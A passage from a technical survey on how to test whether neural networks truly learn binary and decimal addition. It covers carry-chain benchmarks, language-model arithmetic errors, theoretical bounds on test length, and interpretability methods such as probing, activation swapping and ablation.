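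The next obstacle did involve the carry. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry out of the tens column, so a network can learn to write the carry there without learning to add the inputs' hundreds digits. Even after training on both layouts, networks got at most 0.7% of true three-digit sums right, and their outputs at the hundreds position strongly favoured the digit that signals a carry.

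Two further kinds of training data were used to test this explanation. Extra copies of familiar sums had almost no effect. Examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed the networks' preference. On the three-digit tests, the networks now got the two highest digits of the answer right in 31% to 69% of sums, up from at most 4%. They still got the whole answer right in less than 5% of sums, because they did not combine the correct high digits with the correct low ones. Further examples that taught the low digits in the context of the correct high digits raised exact-match accuracy to between 54% and 70%.

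The same study shows why withholding a random fifth of the two-digit sums would not have revealed any of this. A program that only looks up column cases from the other sums gets 100% of the withheld sums right, but it gets none right when the withheld sums are those with sustained carry chains.

### Carry tests in 2026

The name of a test can be a poor guide to how much carrying it requires. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, with the answer written lowest digit first, and then tried three kinds of unusual sums:

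| Test | Example | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard carry" | 999 + 999 = 1998 | 99.99% |
| Numbers that share their first two digits | 314 + 316 = 630 | 99.98% |
| Results within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 890 + 109 = 999 | 98.03% |

In the "hard carry" test, every column sends out a carry, but most would do so without receiving one. If the sums are drawn uniformly from all that qualify, about 70% have no column that depends on an incoming carry to send one out. Sums close to 1,000 are a better test of carrying. To get 999, all three columns must sum to 9 with no carry coming in, and 890 + 109 = 999 differs from 890 + 110 = 1000 in every digit of the answer. The network made most of its errors on the test that contains such pairs, although the edge of the number range may also have contributed.

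Kim and No varied the number of consecutive propagating columns. They used masked diffusion models, which are transformers that start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. These models usually fill in the digit they are most confident about first, but the same trained model can also be made to start with the lowest digit. This separates the effect of the order from the effect of the weights.

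Kim and No's main model had two layers and 350,000 parameters. It trained on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit decimal numbers, with random parts of the answers hidden. They compared it with two models whose training favoured confident predictions. PUMA trains on partly filled answers in which the most confident positions come first. PAPL gives more weight in the loss to digits that the model already predicts well. The ordinary test had 10,000 sums, and each row with long runs had 500.

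| Longest run of propagating columns, at least | Random hiding: most confident first | Random hiding: lowest first | PUMA: most confident first | PUMA: lowest first | PAPL: most confident first | PAPL: lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sums | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 columns | 99.8% | 100% | 86.8% | 100% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| 12 columns | 99.6% | 100% | 86.4% | 100% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
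| 20 columns | 98.4% | 100% | 82.6% | 100% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| 28 columns | 99.2% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The three models perform almost equally well on ordinary sums. On sums with a run of at least 28 propagating columns, one model is wrong nearly every time, whether it chooses its own order or starts at the low end. Another is wrong on 9% of these sums when it chooses its own order and on none when it starts at the low end. Some of the runs have no carry to pass on, so the test also catches models that produce a carry when there is none.

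Kim and No then examined runs that end below the top column. With random hiding and with PUMA, every wrong answer included an error in the first column above the run. That column's own digits determine the carry it sends out, and the models used that carry in place of the one coming in. For example, a column of 5 and 1 sends out no carry, so the model writes 6 even when a carry comes in and the digit should be 7.

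In 751 of 2,281 cases, the PUMA model filled in this digit before any digit of the run. All 751 digits matched the guess, which happened to be right in 441 cases and wrong in 310. Filling in digits this way causes few errors on random sums, because a column's incoming carry usually depends on the digits just below it.

A much larger model had the same weakness. LLaDA-8B, a general-purpose diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, added 32-digit numbers after seeing four worked examples, with no special training. When it wrote the digits it was most confident about first, it got 99.5% of ordinary sums right, 87.0% of those with a run of 8 propagating columns and 91.5% of those with a run of 28. When it wrote the lowest digit first, its accuracy never fell below 99.5%. Each figure comes from 200 sums, so the comparison between the two orders is more reliable than the small differences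 between run lengths.

### AdderBoard

AdderBoard is a challenge to build the transformer with the fewest parameters that correctly adds at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. The rules require an ordinary transformer that writes its answer one symbol at a time. The surrounding program may not pair up digits or pass a carry between steps, because it would then be doing part of the addition.

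The contest ranks trained and hand-coded weights separately. It grew out of an exercise in which two coding agents trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. In one version of the rankings, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, both with a score of 100%. evindor's *MicroAdder* describes a later trained entry with 57. These counts exclude fixed position signals and include shared weights only once. The hand-coded entries are evidence of what a transformer can represent, but it takes a trained entry to show that training can find such weights.

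The 99% threshold allows 100 errors, which is more than the number of sums with a long carry. The table assumes a network that loses every carry of the given length and makes no other mistakes.

| Loses carries that pass through at least | Such carries expected in 10,000 sums | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 columns | 360 | about 96.4% |
| 3 columns | 32 | 99.7% |
| 4 columns | 2.7 | 99.97% |
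| 5 columns | 0.2 | 99.998% |

A network that cannot pass a carry through three columns would therefore qualify. The original 1,644-parameter entry scored 99.04%, so it made enough errors to have failed on every sum that needs such a carry, though there is no evidence that it did. Even a perfect score on the random sums is weak evidence that a network handles longer carries, because one that fails on every carry through five or more columns still has about an 80% chance of making no errors.

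The checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. Failing all ten would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, so their results are worth checking separately. The seed for the random sums is public, so entrants can run the test as often as they like and submit a model that happens to pass. In that case, the 3/N limit from the section on random tests no longer applies.

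Some entries have evidence beyond their score. evindor's network got all 10,010 sums right, including edge cases, and its training data explains why it might handle long carries. At first, 80% of the examples were heavy in carries, and that share fell to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000 of 60,000. evindor credits this schedule with making training reliable below 100 parameters. Price and colleagues' networks failed on carries longer than those in training, but this problem need not arise for a ten-digit adder, because its training examples can include the longest possible carry. The result applies only to ten-digit addition, and the sums tested are a small sample of the 10²⁰ possible pairs.

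### Errors of language models

Large language models learn arithmetic mostly as a by-product of learning from text. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested how well several models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, add two decimal numbers of equal length. They used 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code execution, all the models became clearly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made some errors at 20 digits.

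Most of the wrong answers came from two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. For 555555 + 123456, a shift by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance in about 0.002% of cases. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried from a column that totals 9 or failed to carry from one that totals 10.

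| Model | Errors of either kind | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, not error rates. A close carry error also differs from losing a carry in a long chain. The totals of 9 and 10 include any incoming carry, and only about half of the columns with those totals are propagating columns. A column with digits 4 and 6 and no incoming carry, for example, totals 10 but does not propagate a carry. The errors look more like mistakes about whether a borderline column carries than like a carry signal that weakens with distance.

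Misalignment partly reflects how models split numbers into tokens, the units of text they process. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which appear to process digits one at a time, usually shifted it by one. Models that process single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so grouping is not the only cause.

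Bie and colleagues modeled close carries by assuming that each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p. In tests on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, the position of the first error often roughly matched the prediction, although several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested four models on addition with all tools disabled, and some of the same models on two other repetitive tasks. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short inputs and then dropped sharply as inputs got longer. This decline was faster than the exponential one expected if each step had a fixed, independent chance of error.

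Both findings can be true. Bie and colleagues held the number of borderline columns at 15, so their sums were mostly around 75 digits long. Errors within sums of that length could be nearly independent even if p rises with length. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems into each prompt and counted every kind of error, including misalignment. Either way, one cannot calculate a model's accuracy at 100 digits from its error rate per digit at 20.

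### Written working and calculators

A language model's score depends on whether it answers directly, works through the sum first or calls a calculator. *AI-rithmetic* asks for just the answer, which controls what the model shows, but a reasoning model may still work through the sum before it replies. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these conditions more directly by testing a later model, Gemini 3, at its lowest and highest thinking settings on the same arithmetic tasks, with numbers inside and outside the usual range of lengths. It also tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks.

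Written column addition gives a transformer the state it otherwise lacks. For some experiments on four-digit sums, Dalton used a format in which each line contains the two digits, the incoming carry, their total, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. The model can then read the carry from the previous line. An experimenter can also change the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed, to study how the model represents the carry internally.

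A model that reasons step by step can fail by running out of tokens. In a small pilot, Rivadeneira Quintero let the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B reason this way, with a limit of 1,536 tokens. It solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none of the 20 sums with 20 digits. On 19 of those 20, it reached the limit without a final answer, so the score does not show whether it could carry correctly.

A model with a calculator has to copy the two numbers into the tool and copy the result back out. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually added the numbers with a short Python program. It was much more accurate than the other models, and its errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

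## How far finite testing can reach towards every length

A finite set of tests only covers sums up to some length. Wei's cellular automaton passed tests at a million bits, for example, but those tests did not cover numbers one bit longer. Whether passing a finite set of tests can prove a network correct at every length depends on what we know about the network besides its answers.

### Rules that agree on every test

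A rule can pass any finite test of addition and still be wrong. For example, it could add correctly except on one pair of numbers longer than any in the test, where it answers 0. There are infinitely many such pairs, so infinitely many wrong rules pass the test. Adding more sums to the test removes some of these rules but always leaves infinitely many.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic statement of this problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He defined an operation, "quus", that gives x + y if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past answers fit quus as well as plus, so those answers cannot show whether the person's rule gives 125 or 5 for 68 + 57. Kripke then asked whether any fact about the person could settle which rule they follow. The puzzle is milder for a trained network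 because its weights fix its answer to every sum, but its past answers still do not show how it will answer untested sums.

Rules like quus look contrived, and one might expect a machine to need a lot of extra parts to follow one. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov and colleagues show that three extra states can be enough. Their controllers add on a grid of cells that has no edge. At each step, a controller reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighbouring cell or stops, and changes its state. The sum starts out in a single row, for example as 1111+1, with the controller on the leftmost digit. The correct controller has 11 states, including the one in which it halts, and works like this:

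1. It scans right to the plus sign. It stays in state 0 throughout and leaves every digit unchanged.
2. It goes back to the lowest digit of the first number and puts a marker in the row below it.
3. It erases the lowest remaining digit of the second number, takes it along the lower row to the marker and adds it to the digit above, passing any carry to the left.
4. It moves the marker one column to the left and repeats step 3 until no digits of the second number remain.
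5. It erases the plus sign and the marker, and stops.

The spurious controller has 14 states and differs from the correct one only in step 1, where it counts digits as it scans. It is in state 0 when it has read no digits, and in the new states 11, 12 and 13 when it has read one, two or three. If it reaches the plus sign in any of these states, it does what the correct controller does there. The two then behave identically, because no later step leads back to state 0. If it reads a fourth digit, it writes the digit back and stops. On 1111+1, the correct controller leaves 10000 on the grid, while the spurious one halts on the fourth 1 and leaves 1111+1 unchanged.

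There are 14 strings of one to three bits, counting those with leading zeros, which make 196 pairs. The two controllers make the same writes and moves on every pair, so even a training set with every trace at these lengths would not distinguish the correct one from the faulty one. The length of the second number makes no difference, so a test with second numbers of a thousand bits would still miss the fault if every first number had at most three. Papazov and colleagues built a similar controller for multiplication, with 38 states instead of 32, which goes wrong only when the first number has six or more digits.

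These particular controllers fail on any sum with a longer first number. But the same construction with k counting states instead of three fails only beyond k digits, and it needs 11 + k states. A controller that adds correctly up to 5,000 digits, the longest length Papazov and colleagues tested, and fails at 5,001 would need 5,011 states. A neural network would not need a separate unit for each state, because it can count with a single hidden number that grows slightly at every step.

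Training still usually avoided the spurious rule. Papazov and colleagues used sums of at most three digits to train six networks that had enough hidden numbers to represent it, and five of the six passed the stricter test at 5,000 digits. Both the correct rule and the spurious one fit the training data, so training's tendency towards the correct rule must come from the network's design, its initial weights and the training method. Papazov and colleagues leave open what causes this tendency and how reliable it is. They also do not know whether the sixth network had learned anything like the spurious rule.

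Their results also show that a network can pass a long test and still make mistakes. In a group of nine networks of another type, all nine correctly added ten random pairs of 5,000-digit binary numbers, but only five also correctly added the numbers that repeat one digit. The test starts at 5,000 digits and ends there if the network passes, so a network that passes is not tested at shorter lengths.

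### No general test length for controllers on a grid

Papazov and colleagues prove that, for controllers that read and write an unbounded grid, no algorithm can calculate from two controllers' descriptions how long a test must be to settle whether they always agree. Any algorithm that returns a length for every pair will return one that is too short for some pairs.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. For any program and input, one can build two controllers whose behavior depends only on the length of their own input. Given n symbols, each controller simulates the program for exactly n steps, and both make the same writes and moves. They then finish with different actions if the program has stopped by that point, and with the same action otherwise.

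These two controllers agree on every input if and only if the program never stops. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient test length L for them, running both controllers on all inputs of up to L symbols would show, in finite time, whether the program ever stops. Turing's result makes this impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

The lemma rules out a method that works for all controllers, but proofs about particular ones are still possible. In their 2025 paper, Papazov and colleagues said they relied on random tests because such comparisons are undecidable. A year later they had proofs for eight controllers extracted from trained networks.

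Unlimited memory in the network's hidden units causes the same difficulty as an unlimited external grid. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model built from ReLU units assigns the same probabilities to strings as a given finite-state machine. Their proof assumes that the hidden values are exact fractions, so one hidden unit can store a string of any length as the base-4 digits of a single fraction.

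Real computers round each hidden number to a fixed number of bits, which removes this unlimited memory. A recurrent adder that reads one column at a time also has no grid to write on, so it has only finitely many states. For such machines, a sufficient test length exists.

### A test length for a known number of states

Suppose we know that a network behaves as a transducer with at most m states that reads the columns from the lowest up and starts every sum in the same state. If its output ever differs from that of the two-state adder, it writes a wrong bit within the first m + 1 columns of some input.

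To prove this, we combine the network's states with the adder's two states, giving at most m + 2 states in total. For each number k, we put two states in the same group if they lead to the same written bits on every sequence of k columns.

- For k = 0, all states are in one group, because the machines have not written anything yet.
- As k increases, groups can split but never merge, since states that differ on some k columns also differ on longer inputs.
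- Two states share a group for k + 1 columns exactly when, for each possible column, they write the same bit and lead to states that share a group for k columns. The groups for each k therefore determine the next ones. If one step splits nothing, no later step will.
- Every step that splits something adds at least one group. There is one group at the start and there can be at most m + 2, so at most m + 1 steps can split anything.

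The groups therefore stop changing by k = m + 1. If the network's starting state and the adder's state 0 are still in the same group at that point, the two machines output the same bits on inputs of every length.

Here is the method applied to a faulty network with two states, N0 and N1. The adder's states are A0 and A1. The network follows the adder's rules, except that it loses a carry after the carry has passed through one propagating column.

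| Columns | Groups | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0, A1, N0, N1 | |
| 1 | A0, N0 / A1, N1 | With a carry, a column of two 0s gives 1 instead of 0 |
| 2 | A0, N0 / A1 / N1 | After a propagating column, A1 still has the carry and N1 does not |
| 3 | A0 / N0 / A1 / N1 | A column of two 1s leads from A0 to A1 and from N0 to N1 |

Only inputs of at least three columns distinguish the two starting states, A0 and N0. The network adds every two-column input correctly, but for 011 + 001 it writes 000 instead of 100.

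No smaller bound would work for all networks. A network with m states can use one state for "no carry" and the other m − 1 to count how many columns a carry has travelled, dropping the carry when the count reaches its limit. Such a network adds every input of m columns correctly but gets an input of m + 1 columns wrong.

There are four possible columns, so the full test has 4^(m+1) inputs, which is 64 for m = 2 and about 4.2 million for m = 10. The test also covers all shorter inputs. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, give a similar bound for automata that only accept or reject a string. If two such automata with at most c states each disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most 2c − 2.

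Tsun Chow's W-method, published in 1978 for testing software against a finite-state design, gives the same guarantee without most of the 4^(m+1) inputs. It brings the network into each state of the design and tries every possible column from it. It then adds every sequence of up to m − 2 further columns, in case the network has more states than the adder, and ends each test with an input that reveals the current state. For the adder, this input is a column of two 0s, because the network then outputs its carry.

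For a network with at most two states, the method needs seven sums, written with three bits each: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3. If the network gets 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 right, it must have one state for "no carry" and another for "carry", and these are its only states. The seven sums check the written bit and the next state for all eight combinations of state and column, so a two-state network that passes them is correct at every length. The faulty network in the table fails on 3 + 1.

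| States, at most | Columns in the longest test | All inputs | W-method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 262,144 | 28,672 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.2 million | 458,752 |
| 16 | 17 | 17.2 billion | 1.9 billion |

### Counting the states of a real network

The difficulty is knowing m. Papazov and colleagues (2025) note that d hidden numbers of p bits each can take 2^(pd) values. A single 32-bit number allows 4.3 billion states, so the bound would require inputs with more than four billion columns. A hidden state of 16 such numbers, the size of the GRU in *PLOT*, allows up to 2⁵¹² states, a number with 155 digits.

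This is only an upper limit, because most of those values may never occur and many of the others may behave alike. A trained network could well act as a machine with two or four states, but we can't establish that from its answers alone. If a network is right on every input of L columns, either it is right at every length or it has at least L states that behave differently from one another. A network that adds every pair of 16-bit numbers correctly therefore can't be a faulty machine with 15 or fewer states, but it could be one with 16.

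Rounding can reduce the number of states. If a program rounds each of a network's three hidden units to one of two values after every column, the network has at most eight states, and the 28,672 tests in the table are enough to determine whether it is correct at every length. With four units it has at most 16 states, and the W-method takes about half an hour at a million tests per second. With five units it would take more than 250,000 years at the same rate.

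### Guarantees for transformers

A transformer does not pass a state of fixed size from column to column, so the bound of m + 1 columns does not cover it. Theorists looking for comparable bounds usually ask how long the training inputs must be for a model that fits them all to be right on all longer inputs too. This is another form of the testing question, because if any two models in a class that agree up to length N also agree at every greater length, then N is enough for both training and testing.

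Chen and colleagues show that one can calculate such an N from a limit on the models' complexity exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two given models of the class always agree. Their ideal learner sees every input up to length N and picks the simplest model that fits. If it measured simplicity by the number of states, it would need very little data to learn addition with paired columns, because by the bound above, the 64 inputs of three columns exclude every other machine with at most two states. Chen and colleagues study this learner because gradient descent is too hard to analyse, and nobody has shown that gradient descent also picks the simplest model that fits.

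Much of the work on transformers uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under idealized conditions, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, a 2026 paper, lists those conditions. The learner chooses among transformers of finite precision, fits the training data perfectly and favours simple models. The guarantee applies to a sequence of models trained on longer and longer inputs, and it establishes that some training length is enough without specifying that length.

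Experiments are consistent with this. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols for languages that C-RASP can express, but got steadily worse on the other languages.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every C-RASP program, even those with two layers. The argument resembles the one for controllers on a grid. For any polynomial equation, one can write a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length, one could find out whether a solution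 exists by trying all strings up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. Chen and colleagues had found bounds for one-layer programs and some two-layer programs, but those two-layer programs leave out constant terms that the general language allows.

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, a sufficient length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With p = 16, no test on strings shorter than 65,536 symbols could distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

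These are worst cases, and a particular task may need far less. Yang and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues trained language models on decimal addition. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but models trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60. More examples made little difference beyond a certain amount of data.

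Two other papers give explicit formulas. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study idealized transformers with unlimited input length, whose position signals either repeat with a fixed period or act only over a short distance. They show that a short string can have nearly the same effect on the model as a long one, so close agreement on short strings implies close agreement on long ones. For one layer with p bits of precision, the sufficient length includes a term 2^(p/γ), where γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. With p = 16 and γ = 0.5, that term is about 4.3 billion symbols. Because the agreement is only approximate, exact addition would also require the network's outputs to stay well away from the boundary between 0 and 1.

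Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers that round every operation and have no position signals. They derive a length C such that any two of these transformers that agree on every input up to length C agree on all inputs. They also prove that training on enough random samples limits the error rate on random inputs of every greater length. This guarantee does not apply if the training inputs are shorter than C. At length C, the number of samples required grows as s^C, where s is the number of symbols, but it falls sharply for longer training inputs. For an adder, the guarantee would barely limit errors on long carries, because these are rare in random inputs.

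Their theorem does not cover addition, at least when a model reads paired columns and writes one bit per column. Henry and colleagues explain that a transformer of this kind works like a finite-state machine that can never return to a state it has left. On a long enough input, such a machine must settle in one state. Suppose the input repeats the columns 11, 00, 00. The correct bits are 0, 1, 0, so the two 00 columns need different answers, but a machine that no longer changes state gives both the same answer. Every transformer of this kind therefore fails at some length, however many shorter tests it has passed.

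## Looking inside the network for the carry

A network that answers every test sum correctly may be keeping a carry or reaching the same answers another way. To find out which, researchers examine the numbers inside the network as it adds. They try to read the carry from those numbers, swap them between two sums, or disable the part of the network that seems to hold the carry.

### Reading the carry

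A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. To probe a recurrent adder, we run it on many sums and record its hidden state h and the true carry after each column. We then fit a vector v and a constant d so that v · h + d is positive when the carry is 1 and negative when it is 0.

In some networks, the carry can be seen without a probe. In the small adder of *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, the value of one unit is the carry, and Joulin and Mikolov saw one of their network's stacks switch with the carry. Usually, though, the carry is spread over several units. Anselmi argues that a simple recurrent adder needs at least two hidden units, because one unit cannot keep the latest sum bit and the carry distinct.

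A probe can score well without detecting carries that have travelled far. In a random binary sum, the four columns just before a given column determine the carry into it unless all four propagate. That happens one time in 16, and a guess is then right half the time, so a probe that uses only those four columns can reach 96.9% accuracy. The probe should therefore be tested on long runs of propagating columns, both with and without a carry entering the run.

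Probes of decimal addition have the same problem. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probed the language model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit decimal numbers. The probe read the carry into a middle column from the last layer's activity with 96.8% accuracy. But when the three numbers are random, the digits in the next lower column alone predict that carry about 96% of the time. The probe's score is therefore little evidence that the model tracks carries from columns further to the right.

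Even a probe that works on long runs shows only that the carry can be recovered from the hidden state, and the network may not use it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, also mention that a probe may itself learn to predict the quantity from other information. If the state still contains the input bits, for example, a powerful enough probe can do the addition. A failed probe doesn't show that the carry is absent, because the network may store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

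### Swapping hidden states

A researcher can test whether the network uses the carry by changing it and observing the effect on the answer. For example, a recurrent adder computes two short sums. Run A reads 1, 1 in the first column, and run B reads 0, 0. Both runs read 0, 0 in the second column. The researcher swaps the two runs' hidden states between the first and second columns.

| Run | Columns | Bits written normally | Bits written after the swap |
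|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 then 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 then 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the state holds the carry, swapping it between the two runs makes their second bits change places. But any recurrent network that adds these two sums correctly must produce this result, because the hidden state is all that passes from one column to the next. After the swap, run A continues as run B would have, so swapping the whole state adds nothing to an ordinary test of answers.

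The test is informative when it swaps only the part of the state thought to hold the carry and leaves the rest in place, including the latest sum bit and any traces of earlier columns. If the output bits still change as predicted, that part of the state controls the carry. Two further checks are that a swap between runs with the same carry should change nothing, and that a swapped carry should persist through consecutive columns that propagate it.

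*PLOT* applies this test to its four-bit GRU. Each trial takes two sums and replaces part of the network's hidden state for one with the matching part from the other. It then compares the network's answer with the answer that column addition gives when its carry is replaced in the same way. This comparison comes from a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for research on how networks work internally.

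The difficulty is finding the right part of the state. *PLOT* tries blocks of the 16 hidden numbers, then the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and finally directions that a method called distributed alignment search learns for this purpose. The table gives the averages over five random seeds.

| Part of the hidden state that is swapped | Swaps with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
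| Blocks of hidden numbers | 79.2% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 93.6% |
| Learned directions | 99.1% |

These scores give equal weight to swaps that should change the carry and swaps that should not, so swaps that had no effect would score 50%. The search found each carry in the hidden state directly after the column that produces it, as expected.

The GRU adds all 256 pairs correctly, so the remaining 0.9% is a gap in the explanation. *PLOT* notes that even a high score supports the match only for the swaps tested and does not show that the match is exact. In one run, the three carries took up 2, 8 and 4 learned directions respectively, although each carry is a single bit and the GRU updates its state by the same rule at every column. A harder test would be to learn the directions at one column and use them at all later ones.

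### Removing the mechanism

The third method is to disable the supposed mechanism and check whether the expected errors appear. In a recurrent adder, one could reset the part thought to hold the carry to its "no carry" value after every column. The network should then output a XOR b in every column, answering 0110 for 0111 + 0001, and its errors should fall in exactly the columns that needed an incoming carry. An overall drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because damage to almost any part of a network can cause one.

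Removing a component can make it seem more or less important than it is. Many experiments replace a component's activity with its average, a value that may never occur in normal use, so the resulting errors may have nothing to do with the component's role. If two components do the same job, removing either one alone may have no effect.

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, used removal to study a transformer with one layer that adds five-digit decimal numbers and writes the highest digit first. It trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. Replacing the activity at each position showed that the network does nothing useful until it has read the whole sum, and then calculates each digit one step before writing it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads each look at one column:

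- One adds the two digits in the same column and keeps the last digit of the total.
- One checks the next lower column, which may create a carry, total exactly 9 or do neither.
- One checks whether the column below that creates a carry.

The rest of the layer combines these results. There are 10 · 3 · 2 = 60 combinations, few enough for the network to memorize the right digit for each, though Quirke and Barez did not prove that it does. On sums that need no carry, removing the head that adds the digits raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected if they handle carries.

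This procedure can find a carry only from the column below, or from two columns below if the one in between totals 9. In 445 + 555, the units create a carry and the next two columns both total 9. The network calculates the thousands digit using only the hundreds and tens columns, so it would miss the carry from the units and write 0 instead of the correct 1. Quirke and Barez confirmed that the loss was low on sums such as 45 + 55 and high on sums with longer carry chains, such as 445 + 555.

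About 1.4% of random five-digit sums have a carry that passes through two or more columns, so this fault alone could explain why the network is only about 99% accurate.

### Circuits that resolve long carries

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 larger models, most with two or three layers, on decimal numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training sums to make rare cases, mainly long carries, more common. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million sums. If those sums were uniformly random, about three in a million 13-digit sums would have a carry through six or more columns, so a model could get every such sum wrong and still make fewer than ten errors.

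The procedure gives every column one of three values: 1 if it creates a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U, for uncertain, if its digits total 9. Two neighbouring values combine into the lower column's value if the higher column's value is U, and into the higher column's value otherwise. For 555 + 448, the values from the highest column down are U, U and 1. The first two combine to give U, and U combines with 1 to give 1, so the thousands digit of the answer is 1.

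This is the search rule from the first section, which skips propagating columns until it reaches a column that determines the carry. A network that follows this rule adds exactly at any width it can handle, even though it doesn't pass a carry from column to column.

An automated search found all the required parts, in an order that could work, in each of the 27 accurate models that can add. The other two accurate models only subtract. In four of the models, Quirke and colleagues also swapped activity between sums. When a swap changed only the deciding carry, only the digit that depends on it changed. Control swaps that left the carry the same did not change that digit. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the digit changed in a sudden step, which helps accuracy by removing small errors in the signal.

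Removing single components from these models often had little effect, because several heads deliver the same carry. Quirke and colleagues therefore also disabled everything outside the circuit they had found. In one five-digit model, the circuit had 48 of 152 components and kept 94% of the original accuracy, while a random set of 48 components kept none. With a harsher method, which replaces the disabled components' activity with values from other sums instead of averages, the circuit kept 62%.

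The same test exposed a mistake in the explanation for models that also subtract. In a six-digit model, the circuit lost half or more of its accuracy on subtraction because the original search had missed heads that matter only as a group. Restoring about ten components brought accuracy back to at least 94%. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether any single head picks out the deciding column.

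The models vary considerably. Different heads do the same job in different models, some models compute a carry signal that the procedure does not need, and the final carry becomes readable at different times. An explanation of one model therefore does not apply in detail to another that gives the same answers.

### A network that adds by analogue conversion

*Reverse Engineering* describes a 422-parameter feedforward network, with layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, that adds 8-bit numbers modulo 256. Primozic expected to find logic gates in the network but found something else.

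The post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* traces how the network turns the bits into a single quantity and reads the answer from it.

The first layer's weights roughly double from one bit to the next. One unit has weights of about 0.37, 0.73 and 1.46 on three neighbouring bits of one number, almost the same weights on the matching bits of the other, and weights near 0 on the rest. With weights like these, a unit's weighted sum is proportional to the total of the two numbers, or of their lower parts. Digital-to-analogue converters, which turn bits into a voltage, use the same doubling.

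The unit then applies a wave-shaped function to this total. Counting upwards in binary shows why that helps. The lowest bit alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the next one goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and bit k repeats every 2ᵏ⁺¹ numbers. Each sum bit is therefore a square wave in the total T = x + y. With an ideal sine wave, bit k of the sum is 1 exactly when

sin(π(T + ½) / 2ᵏ) < 0

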